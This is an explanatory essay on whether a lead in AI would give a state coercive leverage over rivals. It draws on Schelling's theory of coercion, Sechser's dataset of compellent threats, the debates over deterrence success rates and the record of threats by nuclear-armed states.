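# Can a Lead in AI Give a State Coercive Power over Other States?

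## How a coercive threat works and what an AI lead would have to add

In the study of international politics, coercion means getting another state to choose what you want by threatening harm. Governments have used threats to obtain territory, stop weapons programmes and reverse each other's policies, and scholars have studied the practice closely since the early nuclear age. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) raise the new question of how much coercive leverage a state would gain from an AI lead, meaning markedly more capable AI than its rivals, or more of it in use. Coercive leverage here means what the state could obtain by threat alone, beyond what others would have conceded anyway.

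Some powerful people believe that a lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The survey *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more developed version of this belief, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences with few resources, and from then on to dictate terms to other states.

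Research on past threats gives reason to doubt that a lead in AI would give a state coercive power. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) notes that states usually threaten much weaker opponents, and that these threats often fail. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the American one and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet Washington has shown no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop its nuclear programme.

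Others worry more about what frightened rivals might do first than about what the leader could extract. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI will give anyone overwhelming power, but they think a rival who expected it to might resort to preventive action, meaning sabotage or war now because an adversary is likely to be much stronger later.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "power" as one quantity. A threat works only if several conditions are met at once, and a lead in AI could make some of them easier to meet and others harder.

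### Threats and force

Most of the vocabulary of coercion comes from *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which takes or destroys something directly, whatever the other side chooses. In his example, hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The injuries might look the same, but victims of coercion can escape further harm by doing as the attacker wishes.

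Brute force can achieve only what doesn't require the target's cooperation. An army can occupy a mine or wreck a laboratory, but force alone cannot make a government sign a treaty, hand over an archive or keep a promise for twenty years. A threat can, if the target finds obeying less painful than refusing. The American army captured Mexico City in 1847 and, in Schelling's account, traded it for everything the United States wanted from the war. The state making the threat doesn't have to be the stronger one. According to Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), North Vietnam eventually coerced the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans were willing to accept.

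Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a state from changing the existing situation. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin is a standard case, because it was clear to everyone what the garrison was there to resist. Compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat meant to make a state change the existing situation. In June 1945, for example, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley, a province of northern Italy that France intended to annex. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and the threat worked.

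Deterrence and compellence place different demands on the challenger, the state that makes the threat. To deter, it can set up the threat, for example by laying a minefield, and wait for the target to decide whether to trigger it. To compel, it has to start something itself and be able to stop when the target gives way. It also has to specify how far the target must pull back and set a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that the target can ignore the demand. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both forms. American warnings failed to deter the Soviet Union from installing missiles on the island, so President Kennedy had to compel their removal. Schelling admired the naval quarantine because it gave a compellent threat some of the advantages of a deterrent one. Once the ships were in place, Moscow had to choose whether to collide with them.

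The same threat can look like deterrence to one state and compellence to another. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, describes a dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington saw itself as deterring an attack on Taiwan, while China saw the threats as an attempt to force it to accept its own division. Schelling noted that the distinction also blurs when the target is already doing what the threat is meant to stop, because the target must visibly stop to comply. By that reasoning, a demand that a rival shut down an AI programme already under way is compellence, whatever the challenger calls it.

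Threats can also work by punishment or by denial. A threat of punishment is a threat to hurt the target if it refuses, while a threat of denial aims to convince the target that resistance, or an attack it is planning, will fail. Hitler used both on the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, in 1938. He said that one order from him would make the "ridiculous scarecrows" on the frontier vanish overnight, which was denial, and that afterwards nobody would be able to hold back the vengeance, which was punishment. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller applies this distinction to states that fear attacks on their AI facilities. They can harden and hide the facilities, which is denial, or threaten to retaliate, which is punishment.

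### The target's calculation

Coercion, Schelling wrote, requires finding a bargain: the target must be better off doing what the challenger wants than not, once it takes the threatened penalty into account. One can write that condition down. The inequality below is this reference's own device, a way of keeping the parts of a threat apart, and it has no standing as an established formula. The target complies when

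(p − q) × C > v + f + h

C is the harm that the challenger threatens, and p is the target's estimate of the chance that the harm will follow if it refuses. Strategists call a threat with a high p credible. q is the chance that the harm will come even if the target complies, and the challenger's stated or implied promise to keep q low is its assurance. The target weighs the threat against three losses from giving in: v, the value of what it hands over; f, the loss it expects from later demands that yielding invites; and h, the damage at home and abroad from being seen to yield.

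A target that refuses expects to lose p × C. If it complies, it still expects to lose q × C, because the harm may come anyway, plus v + f + h. It therefore complies when p × C > q × C + v + f + h, which rearranges to (p − q) × C > v + f + h.

Each term has a counterpart in the literature. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) summarises Schelling's requirements as a threat that the target understands, costs to something it values, credibility, and reassurance that it will not be punished even if it complies. Brown University's summary of Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* calls the tension between credibility and reassurance the "assurance dilemma". On v, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* (Sechser) observes that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. On f, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018)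 finds that states yield more readily when they do not expect further challenges.

Suppose a state with a modest AI lead demands that a neighbour give up a disputed island, and threatens cyberattacks on the neighbour's power grid and ports. A few years later, its lead is much larger and it makes the same demand of a similar neighbour.

| Term | Modest lead | Larger lead |
|---|---|---|
| C, harm threatened | 100 | 150 |
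| p, chance of harm after refusal | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| q, chance of harm after compliance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| v, worth of the island | 20 | 20 |
| f, expected loss to later demands | 5 | 20 |
| h, cost of being seen to yield | 5 | 10 |
| (p − q) × C | 50 | 45 |
| v + f + h | 30 | 50 |
| The target | complies | refuses |

The larger lead makes the threat worse and more believable, but the threat still fails. Had only C and p risen, the comparison would have been 90 against 30 and the target would have given in easily. The rise in q has the largest effect. It halves the left side from 90 to 45, because a target that expects to suffer either way has less reason to give in. With that change alone, the target would still have given up the island, since 45 exceeds 30. It refuses only because it also expects a much stronger challenger to make further demands and finds surrender more humiliating, which together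 raise the right side above 45.

These numbers are illustrative, not evidence about the world. A reader who thinks that q would stay at 0.1 however strong the challenger became can consistently conclude that bigger leads bring bigger concessions. The example shows that the two sides of this debate must disagree about how q changes with the challenger's strength. It also shows that modest changes can reverse the result. If the stronger state could persuade its neighbour that q was 0.35 instead of 0.4, the left side would be 52.5 and the neighbour would give up the island. A side payment or a smaller demand would help too. In the fuller abstract of *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that challengers who recognise that yielding would damage the target's reputation can use these methods to offset the damage, though he thinks military strength makes it harder for them to judge.

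The same terms show why a target loses less by complying with a deterrent threat. A deterred state keeps everything it already has, so v is only the value of the gain it forgoes. h is close to zero because the state need not admit that it was deterred. Schelling noted that China never had to acknowledge that American threats kept it away from Taiwan, whereas the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. f is also small, because standing still gives the challenger nothing with which to press a further demand. Assurance is easier too, because every day that the target stays back and nobody shoots confirms the promise.

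The example becomes a case of deterrence if f and h are set to zero and everything else stays the same. With the modest lead, a threat of harm worth a little over 40 is then enough to deter, whereas compelling takes a little over 60. With the larger lead, the comparison is 45 against 20, so the state that could not obtain the island could still stop its neighbour from seizing one. Deterrence can fail, however, if the target is convinced that an attack is coming regardless, because, as Schelling warned, it then has even more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

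The letters in the inequality stand for the target's beliefs, and AI makes those unusually unreliable. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead and by how much. The inequality also treats a government as a single decision-maker. Schelling thought that Hitler could not be coerced but that some of his generals could, and in such a case a threat works only if it shifts power inside the target state.

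More seriously, the inequality leaves out the case where the challenger can simply take the object. If the neighbour is certain to lose the island whatever it decides, refusing saves nothing and v drops out of the calculation. With the larger lead, the neighbour would then compare 45 with 30 and give in. A threat of denial works this way, which is why the size of an AI lead matters so much.

### Three sizes of AI lead

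The smallest lead is a few months in the quality of models. The United States had roughly this lead over China in early 2026. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), by the blogger jhallard, put the gap at about seven months. Some people think even this could be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He argues that AI systems will at some point do most AI research. A state's progress would then depend on the quality of the systems it already has, so the leader would pull further ahead each month.

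Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival still using today's systems yet give no decisive edge over one only slightly behind. How much a small lead matters depends on how AI improves as resources grow. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a study from OpenAI, distinguish gentle improvement from abrupt jumps, and add an intermediate case of "spiky" AI with extraordinary ability in narrow areas such as cybersecurity. If improvement is gentle, a seven-month lead adds almost nothing to C. If it is abrupt, or if the spike is in an ability that can hurt people, the same lead could add a great deal.

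A better AI model threatens no one until somebody uses it. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, which enables other capabilities but is not itself a weapon. A lead in fielded military systems is harder to obtain than a lead in models, because it requires better drones, sensors, cyber tools and planning software in the hands of units that know how to use them. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of further decisions before an army can fight with it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut, and told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

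*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) forecasts that a government equipped with AI will have weapons and defences more than one generation ahead and will be able to make decisions in real time. In the terms above, that would raise C and probably p. Lonergan thinks that speed and autonomy can make threats more credible but also weaken reassurance, since a target may doubt that anyone could halt an automated attack once it had complied. That doubt raises q. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the security analyst Sam Winter-Levy argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend on a "balance of nerves", meaning how much each state is willing to suffer or risk rather than give way. On his account, a state cannot press a nuclear rival over its territory or the survival of its regime without risking nuclear escalation, however large its conventional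 superiority.

The largest lead would remove that limit. A decisive strategic advantage, as Patell and Guest define it, is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give a state this advantage. Dan Hendrycks and his co-writers agree in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which according to Amadori and colleagues suggests that the sole possessor of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes seriously the possibility that a large lead would let one state disarm a nuclear rival. Fearon does not expect AI to end nuclear vulnerability, and it remains disputed whether any lead could grow this large.

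A state with an advantage of that kind could often act without bargaining. It could destroy a rival's AI programme outright, which is brute force rather than coercion, so the inequality does not apply. It would still need coercion for anything that required the other government's cooperation, and some proponents want to avoid the strike altogether. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it has clearly won and then offer China a deal. The United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept a regime to stop the technology spreading. Whether China agreed would depend on q and f. It would have to believe that a state that nobody could restrain any longer would keep its word, and it would have to accept limits on the one technology that might protect it if that state did not.

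## How often threats to compel succeed, and why they are harder than threats to deter

Political scientists have tried to count how often governments gave in to demands backed by force, but for decades they had little suitable data. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent". Researchers studying threats usually used general lists of international disputes, which include airspace violations and exchanges of fire between border guards as well as ultimatums. Sechser's 2011 Militarized Compellent Threats dataset includes only demands. It covers 210 episodes from the armistice of November 1918 to 2001.

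### What counts as a compellent threat

Sechser includes an episode only if one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation in some material way, and made clear that it would use military force if the target refused. He leaves out the 1950 warning by Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the United States should not cross the 38th parallel into North Korea, because American troops had not yet entered the North and the United States could have complied without moving any troops. Some scholars call the warning compellent because Washington had already approved the crossing. Sechser also leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and terrorist groups, and demands so vague that the target might have misunderstood them.

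Sometimes a state seizes what it wants and only then tells the previous owner to renounce its claim. Sechser excludes these cases too, because the owner can comply by doing nothing, which makes the threat closer to deterrence. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the island of Imia, which Turkey calls Kardak, and warning each other off. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union made no compellent threat when it shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962, since it hoped to finish the launch sites before the Americans found them. In 1986, an earlier researcher, Petersen, had counted the missiles as a compellent threat and every war as a failed one, including the 1973 attack on Israel, which Egypt and Syria launched without making any demand. Counting wars that way makes compellence look less effective than it is.

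Some of the remaining threats were probably insincere. A government may be bluffing in the hope of an easy win, or may have already decided on war and want a refusal as a pretext, as Austria did with its ultimatum to Serbia in 1914. Sechser keeps such threats when they fall within his period, because insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight. The failures he counts therefore include some threats that the challenger never expected to work.

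He grades the target's response as full compliance, partial compliance or none, and records separately whether the challenger then took what it wanted by force. The 1990 threat to make Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, even though the United States and its allies drove the Iraqi army out a few months later. The dataset is useful here because it separates the effects of threats from the effects of force.

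Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. The rate would be higher if partial compliance also counted as success.

Militarily stronger challengers succeeded less often. Challengers that spent more on their militaries than their targets got their way in 59 of 163 episodes (36.2%), compared with 28 of 47 (59.6%) for those that did not. If spending made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand. Nuclear-armed challengers facing non-nuclear targets succeeded even less often. Sechser warns that these simple two-way comparisons cannot replace an analysis that controls for other differences between the cases.

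### The comparison with deterrence

The best-known figure for deterrence comes from Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who studied crises in which one state threatened to attack another and a third state, the defender, threatened to step in. Specialists call this extended immediate deterrence, extended because the defender is protecting another state and immediate because an attack already looks possible. General deterrence keeps a state from seriously considering an attack in the first place.

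*What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 such cases between 1900 and 1980. Defenders tended to succeed when they had close economic and political ties with the threatened state and when the local military balance favoured them. Formal alliances, the overall strategic balance and the defender's firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) reports that Huth and Russett later revised the list to 58 cases and counted 34 successes, or 59%. Sechser also cites Danilovic's estimate that extended deterrent threats among great powers succeeded 50% of the time. Both figures are higher than Sechser's 41.4% for compellence, which fits the usual belief that compelling is harder, though he rightly calls this conclusion tentative.

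Studies of compellence and studies of deterrence define success differently. Sechser requires the target to carry out the main substance of the demand. Huth and Russett count a success if the attack does not come, and their later coding allows for fighting that kills fewer than about 200 people. In 1970, for example, Syria sent forces into Jordan and then halted under American and Israeli pressure. Huth and Russett scored this as successful deterrence because the deaths stayed below their threshold. They also scored the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success, while the deterrence scholars Alexander George and Richard Smoke scored it as a failure. The Soviet Union did not attack the Western garrison, but it did challenge the Western position in the city. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduces a dataset for 1895 to 1985, tries to reduce such disputes by treating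 compromise as a midpoint between success and failure.

Successful deterrence is also hard to see. Borghard (2021) points out in *Assumption #2*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that nothing happens when deterrence works. A list of crises omits every government that never thought of attacking because it expected to lose, which makes deterrence look less effective than it is. Deterrence can also look more effective than it is, since a state that backs off may never have meant to attack. Huth and Russett conceded in 1984 that nobody can judge definitively why an attacker held back, although they were satisfied that the defender's threat was largely responsible in their cases. Sechser thinks compellence gives clearer evidence because the target has to change something, and a challenger is unlikely to demand what the target was about to hand over anyway.

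In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) reexamined Huth and Russett's cases and rejected most of them. By Fearon's account, they accepted only ten as real deterrence encounters and found at most two successes. In most of the rejected cases, they saw no convincing evidence that the challenger meant to attack or that the defender meant to fight.

In other cases, Lebow and Stein thought Huth and Russett had mistaken compellence for deterrence. One was the dispute over American threats to China in the 1950s, which each side saw differently. Another was Panama's revolt against Colombia in 1903. The United States could say that it was deterring an invasion of a new state, but Colombia was losing a province and could comply only by letting the revolt succeed. Lebow and Stein list eight encounters in which they think the supposed defender was compelling, and they judge that five of these attempts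 worked. On their reading, compellence succeeded more often than deterrence. Samples of eight and ten cases cannot establish that, but they show how much the usual ranking of deterrence above compellence depends on who classifies the cases.

Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected the charge. Lebow and Stein had classed the American effort in 1961 to make the Soviet Union restrain its allies in Laos as a compellence success. Huth and Russett replied that the United States had made no military threat against the Soviet Union. They had coded what states visibly did, such as moving troops and issuing warnings, because many crises lack documents that would settle what leaders intended. Their method is easier to repeat, but, as Lebow and Stein complained, it cannot distinguish a real intention to attack from a show of one.

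### States choose their crises

Fearon argues that a more basic problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to code the cases. States decide which disputes to enter based partly on how they expect the other side to respond. This selection effect can reverse the relationships a researcher finds in a list of crises.

In an invented example, 100 governments would like to attack a small state whose protector everyone expects to fight. Ninety never threaten it. The other ten are very determined, and when the protector mobilises, three back down and seven attack. Another 100 governments would like to attack a small state whose protector seems indifferent. Sixty threaten it, many of them hoping for an easy gain. The protector surprises them by mobilising, and 36 back down while 24 attack. A researcher who studies only the crises will find that the seemingly indifferent protector's deterrent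 threats worked 60% of the time and the committed protector's only 30%, even though the state with the committed protector was attacked seven times and the other 24 times.

Fearon finds the pattern in real crises. In 1903 Germany was using gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts, having made inquiries in Washington and concluded that the Americans were unlikely to object. Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, but he backed Austria anyway. Russia's military preparations convinced the German government that Russia would fight, but did not deter it, because it had already accepted that risk.

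Fearon (1994) had drawn out an implication of this in an earlier article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. A defender's threats during a crisis should fail more often when there were signs beforehand that it cared about the issue, and succeed more often when there were signs of its military strength. His reanalysis of Huth and Russett's cases supported the argument.

The same filter must affect Sechser's figures. A government that expects a request to succeed on its own has no reason to add a threat, so his list omits the easiest concessions. Governments also seldom make demands that look hopeless, which leaves out most of the hardest cases too. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so 41.4% could be above or below the success rate for all the threats that states might make.

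Selection probably also explains part of the odd result on military spending. A weaker state has little reason to threaten a stronger one unless it cares a great deal about the issue and suspects that the stronger state does not. In 1922 and 1923, Turkey demanded that British, French and Italian troops leave territory that it claimed from Greece. The land mattered more to Turkey than to distant governments that had just fought a world war. A strong state can be less selective about its threats. The 59.6% rate may therefore reflect how carefully weaker challengers picked their disputes, and it doesn't show that a state would improve its chances by becoming weaker.

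### The American record after the Cold War

The United States after 1991 is the closest historical parallel to a state with a broad technological lead. The best-known study of its record of coercion is a 2003 book edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, which covers Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo, North Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Iraq and the response to terrorism. According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, the book examines 15 cases, with no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. In *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, a review of the book, Norton (2004) reports that Art himself put the failure rate at two in three.

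The book's publisher, the U.S. Institute of Peace, says that the American government turned to coercive diplomacy eight times in this period, so the total of 15 depends on how one divides long disputes into cases. Sechser's dataset counts American threats against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s as successes, while the book covers all three countries but lists no complete success. Haiti is hard to classify because General Raoul Cédras, who had taken power in a coup, agreed to go in 1994 only after he had confirmed that an invasion force was on its way. Norton wonders whether that was coercion succeeding at the last minute or a very short war. He also reports that the chapter on North Korea argues, persuasively in his view, that North Korea coerced the United States in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

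Some of the failed threats may not have been serious attempts to compel. Art acknowledges that leaders sometimes make threats to show voters that they have tried everything short of war. Norton adds that a state that has already decided to fight loses little by making one last demand, even if it is unlikely to work.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) finds that strong states in general prevail only a third of the time, close to Art's figure and to the 36.2% for Sechser's better-armed challengers. Sechser's dataset and Art and Cronin's book cover some of the same crises, so the agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems.

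*Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020), published by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports a higher success rate than Art's. It analyses more than 100 American uses of force short of war between 1991 and 2018, which succeeded about as often as they failed. One reason for the higher rate may be that the study includes efforts to stop governments from acting as well as efforts to make them act.

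The study's most useful finding for designing a threat is that vague American demands were less likely to work. The Stimson Center offers two explanations. The target may misunderstand the demand and defy it by accident, or it may conclude that Washington has not settled on a position and will change it under pressure. Demands about AI could easily be vague. "Stop developing dangerous AI" leaves a rival guessing which systems and what kind of development are covered, and who decides, whereas "Admit inspectors to these three data centres by March" specifies the action, the place and the deadline. Because Sechser excludes vague demands, his 41.4% success rate covers only threats whose targets knew what the challenger wanted, and vague threats would probably do worse.

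Moving forces into a region from outside it improved the odds of success. Economic sanctions reduced the odds, whether the United States had imposed them beforehand or added them once military pressure began. The Stimson Center suspects that targets take sanctions as a sign that Washington would rather not fight. Another possible explanation is that governments use sanctions in the disputes that are hardest to begin with.

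| Source | Threats counted | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | Demands for material change, any state, 1918–2001 | 210 | 41.4% full compliance |
| Huth and Russett, revised list | Extended immediate deterrence | 58 | 59% successful |
| Lebow and Stein's recount | The same, after exclusions | 10 | At most 2 successes |
| Art and Cronin | American coercive diplomacy after the Cold War | 15 | About a third successful, none completely |
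| Stimson Center | American deterrence and compellence, 1991–2018 | More than 100 | About half successful |

### Why compelling might be harder

Threats to compel may fail because the challenger has to make the first move, as Schelling pointed out, and the target may doubt that it will. Some of Sechser's evidence fits this, since threats accompanied by mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres worked much more often than threats without them. But if this doubt were the main obstacle, heavily armed challengers should succeed more often, because they have less to fear from a war, and in Sechser's data they succeed less often. Doubt can explain some failed threats, but it doesn't explain well why strong challengers fail so often.

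Barry Posen, a scholar of military strategy, instead emphasized that yielding invites further demands. Many cases in Sechser's own list fit this view. China was the target 24 times, more than any other state, mostly because Japan repeatedly made demands of it in the 1930s. After the First World War, Britain and France threatened Germany again with each new reparations demand. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and territory from Finland. The three Baltic states agreed, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer. Finland refused, fought, and lost more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded, but it remained independent.

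Statistical evidence also supports this explanation. According to Cebul and colleagues' summary of Sechser's later work, targets are more likely to refuse when the challenger is nearby, has been aggressive towards them before, or can project its power over long distances. Each of these makes a further demand more likely. Each should also make the original threat more believable and so encourage compliance, yet targets are more likely to resist. Sechser accepts that his data cannot prove that fear of the next demand causes the refusals, but of the explanations listed, this one has the best support from the historical record.

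Threats to compel may also be harder because targets don't want to be seen to yield. Robert Art thinks that compellence engages the target's passions more directly than deterrence does, because it inflicts pain and humiliation. This is plausible, and leaders do try to disguise concessions. But Sechser did not record how humiliating each demand was, and it would be hard to judge this without being influenced by how the target reacted. Experiments can isolate the effect of humiliation better than a list of crises can.

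Psychologists have found that people will run larger risks to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain of the same size. Only a compelled state has to give up something it already has, so it should fight harder than a deterred one. The finding is well established for individuals, and Huth and Russett acknowledge it in their 1990 reply, but applying it to crises is less secure. A government deciding on war is a group of people with advisers and procedures, and may not behave like a person in an experiment. It is also often unclear which side is facing a loss. Huth found in his case studies that defensive motives weighed heavily with a number of would-be attackers. Bethmann Hollweg was deeply pessimistic about Germany's position when he supported Austria, and probably saw himself as preventing a loss. If the targets of deterrence often feel that they are losing too, loss aversion cannot explain much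 of the difference between the two kinds of threat.

Strong states may also ask for too much. A challenger that expects to win a war will be tempted to raise its demand until refusal becomes likely, and it may misjudge how much the target is willing to concede. The low success rate of challengers with larger military budgets supports this explanation indirectly. However, Sechser classifies demands by subject, such as territory, policy, reparations or leadership, and not by size, so his dataset cannot show whether strong states demanded more. The same pattern could arise if weak challengers choose their disputes carefully and strong ones issue insincere ultimatums.

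### From past threats to an AI lead

No state in Sechser's sample had an AI lead, but many had large advantages of other kinds. For a modest lead, a sensible starting estimate is that a stronger state demanding a material change under threat of force gets full compliance a little more than a third of the time. That estimate may be too high. Dziubinski (2004) found in *Compellence* that the success of compellent threats dropped rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, although states kept making them at the historic rate. Existing theories did not explain the drop. An average over the whole century therefore mixes two quite different periods, and the later one is more like the present.

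People who expect an AI lead to be decisive can fairly object that Sechser's sample contains few challengers whose superiority made resistance pointless. Military spending is a crude measure of superiority, and few of those challengers could have disabled an opponent's defences with little harm to themselves. But the Soviet Union came about as close to that position in 1939 as states making threats usually do, and Finland, one of its four targets, still fought. Anyone who expects future targets to behave differently has to explain how AI would change reasoning like Finland's, which seems to have depended less on the military odds than on what Moscow would want next.

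A state can also have a good deal of leverage even if its threats often fail. The better-armed challengers in Sechser's dataset succeeded less often than the others, but they made far more threats and so won 59 full concessions to the others' 28. A state with an AI lead might likewise fail with most of its threats and still gain more than it could have before. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on the value of the concessions and the harm from the failures, some of which end in war. Sechser's figures measure neither.

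A state could benefit from a lead in two ways that Sechser deliberately excludes from his data because he set out to study threats. Weaker states might accommodate the leader before it demanded anything, as small neighbours of great powers often do. Or the leader might use drones or cyberattacks to seize what it wanted without making a demand, then deter the victim from taking it back. An estimate of the overall value of an AI lead would have to include both.

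Rivals may be unsure who is ahead in AI, and Fearon's argument implies that their beliefs about this determine which crises happen. If rivals underrate the leader, they will challenge it more often, and many of the challengers will be opportunists who back down when they see what it can do. If they overrate it, only desperate states will stand up to it, and its threats will seem to fail even though most rivals have kept out of its way. A future researcher could therefore find a high success rate even if the lead brought little leverage, or a low one even if it brought a lot.

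In the deterrence cases Huth and Russett studied, the forces available near the threatened state helped the defender, but the overall strategic balance did not. This result may be a better guide to whether a threat will succeed than any overall success rate, though it may not hold for compellence. If it does, a lead in systems fielded near a disputed island would add more to a threat than a lead in AI models.

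## What nuclear superiority shows about a technological lead

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a sudden military lead. Only the United States had a bomb that could destroy a city from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Since then, nuclear-armed states have repeatedly threatened states without nuclear weapons. If a large technological lead were enough to make other governments give way, the record of those threats should show it.

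### How often nuclear-armed challengers succeed

In Sechser's dataset of compellent threats, a nuclear-armed state threatened a non-nuclear one in 33 episodes and got full compliance in six (18.2%). In the other 177 episodes, where the challenger had no such advantage, targets complied fully in 81 (45.8%). If nuclear weapons made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

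Even the six successes seem to have had little to do with the bomb. They are Soviet threats against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, an American threat against the Dominican Republic in 1961, and American threats against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks that only the 1956 threat could plausibly have raised the prospect of nuclear attack. Britain, France and Israel had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to London and Paris warning of what "rocket weapons" could do to them. The allies then called off their assault. *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a January 2024 draft paper by Downes and Glaser, reports that scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure for this. The Soviet Union could not yet hit either country with nuclear weapons, and the British government took the letter calmly.

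In *Standoffs*, a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) apply a stricter test to the same data. A threat succeeds only if the target meets every demand without the challenger using force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. Using a statistical model that controls for influences such as the stakes, the conventional balance and past conflict between the two states, they estimate a 29% chance of success with nuclear weapons and 41% without, but the difference is not statistically significant. They therefore conclude only that nuclear weapons do not help a compellent threat, not that they harm it.

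### Why the bomb makes a poor threat

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger could seize the disputed object or punish the target with few consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons do not help it do either. A nuclear strike on a disputed city would destroy what the challenger wanted, and a strike would not have found Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001 or freed the American hostages in Tehran in 1979. Where force could have achieved the goal, the challenger usually had conventional forces that could do it better.

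A state could easily use nuclear weapons to punish a target that refused a concession, but doing so would be politically ruinous. It could expect sanctions and isolation, and other states would have a reason to join against it or build bombs of their own. The challenger's survival is rarely at stake, so few targets believe that it would accept these consequences. In the inequality, nuclear weapons make the threatened harm, C, enormous, but the target's estimate of the chance of suffering it, p, is tiny. A harm of 10,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts for only 10 in the target's calculation, while the cyberattacks in the island example, a harm of 100 with a probability of 0.6, count for 60.

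A leader could try to raise p through brinkmanship, which means creating a danger that nobody fully controls, for instance by putting nuclear forces on alert. Sechser and Fuhrmann think that leaders dislike giving up control and seldom take brinkmanship far. Nuclear-armed challengers mobilised or displayed military force in 78% of their threats, hardly more than the 74% for other challengers. Automating the decision to launch might also raise p, and *Credible Threats* (Lewis 2026) cites a study of that possibility by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz.

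Harder demands do not seem to explain why nuclear-armed states' threats fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that demands over territory or leadership, which targets resist most, made up 51% of nuclear-armed challengers' threats and 72% of other challengers' threats. Some threats failed even though the target would have given up little by complying. In 1968, North Korea refused to release the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American surveillance ship, although the United States could have destroyed the country and North Korea had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

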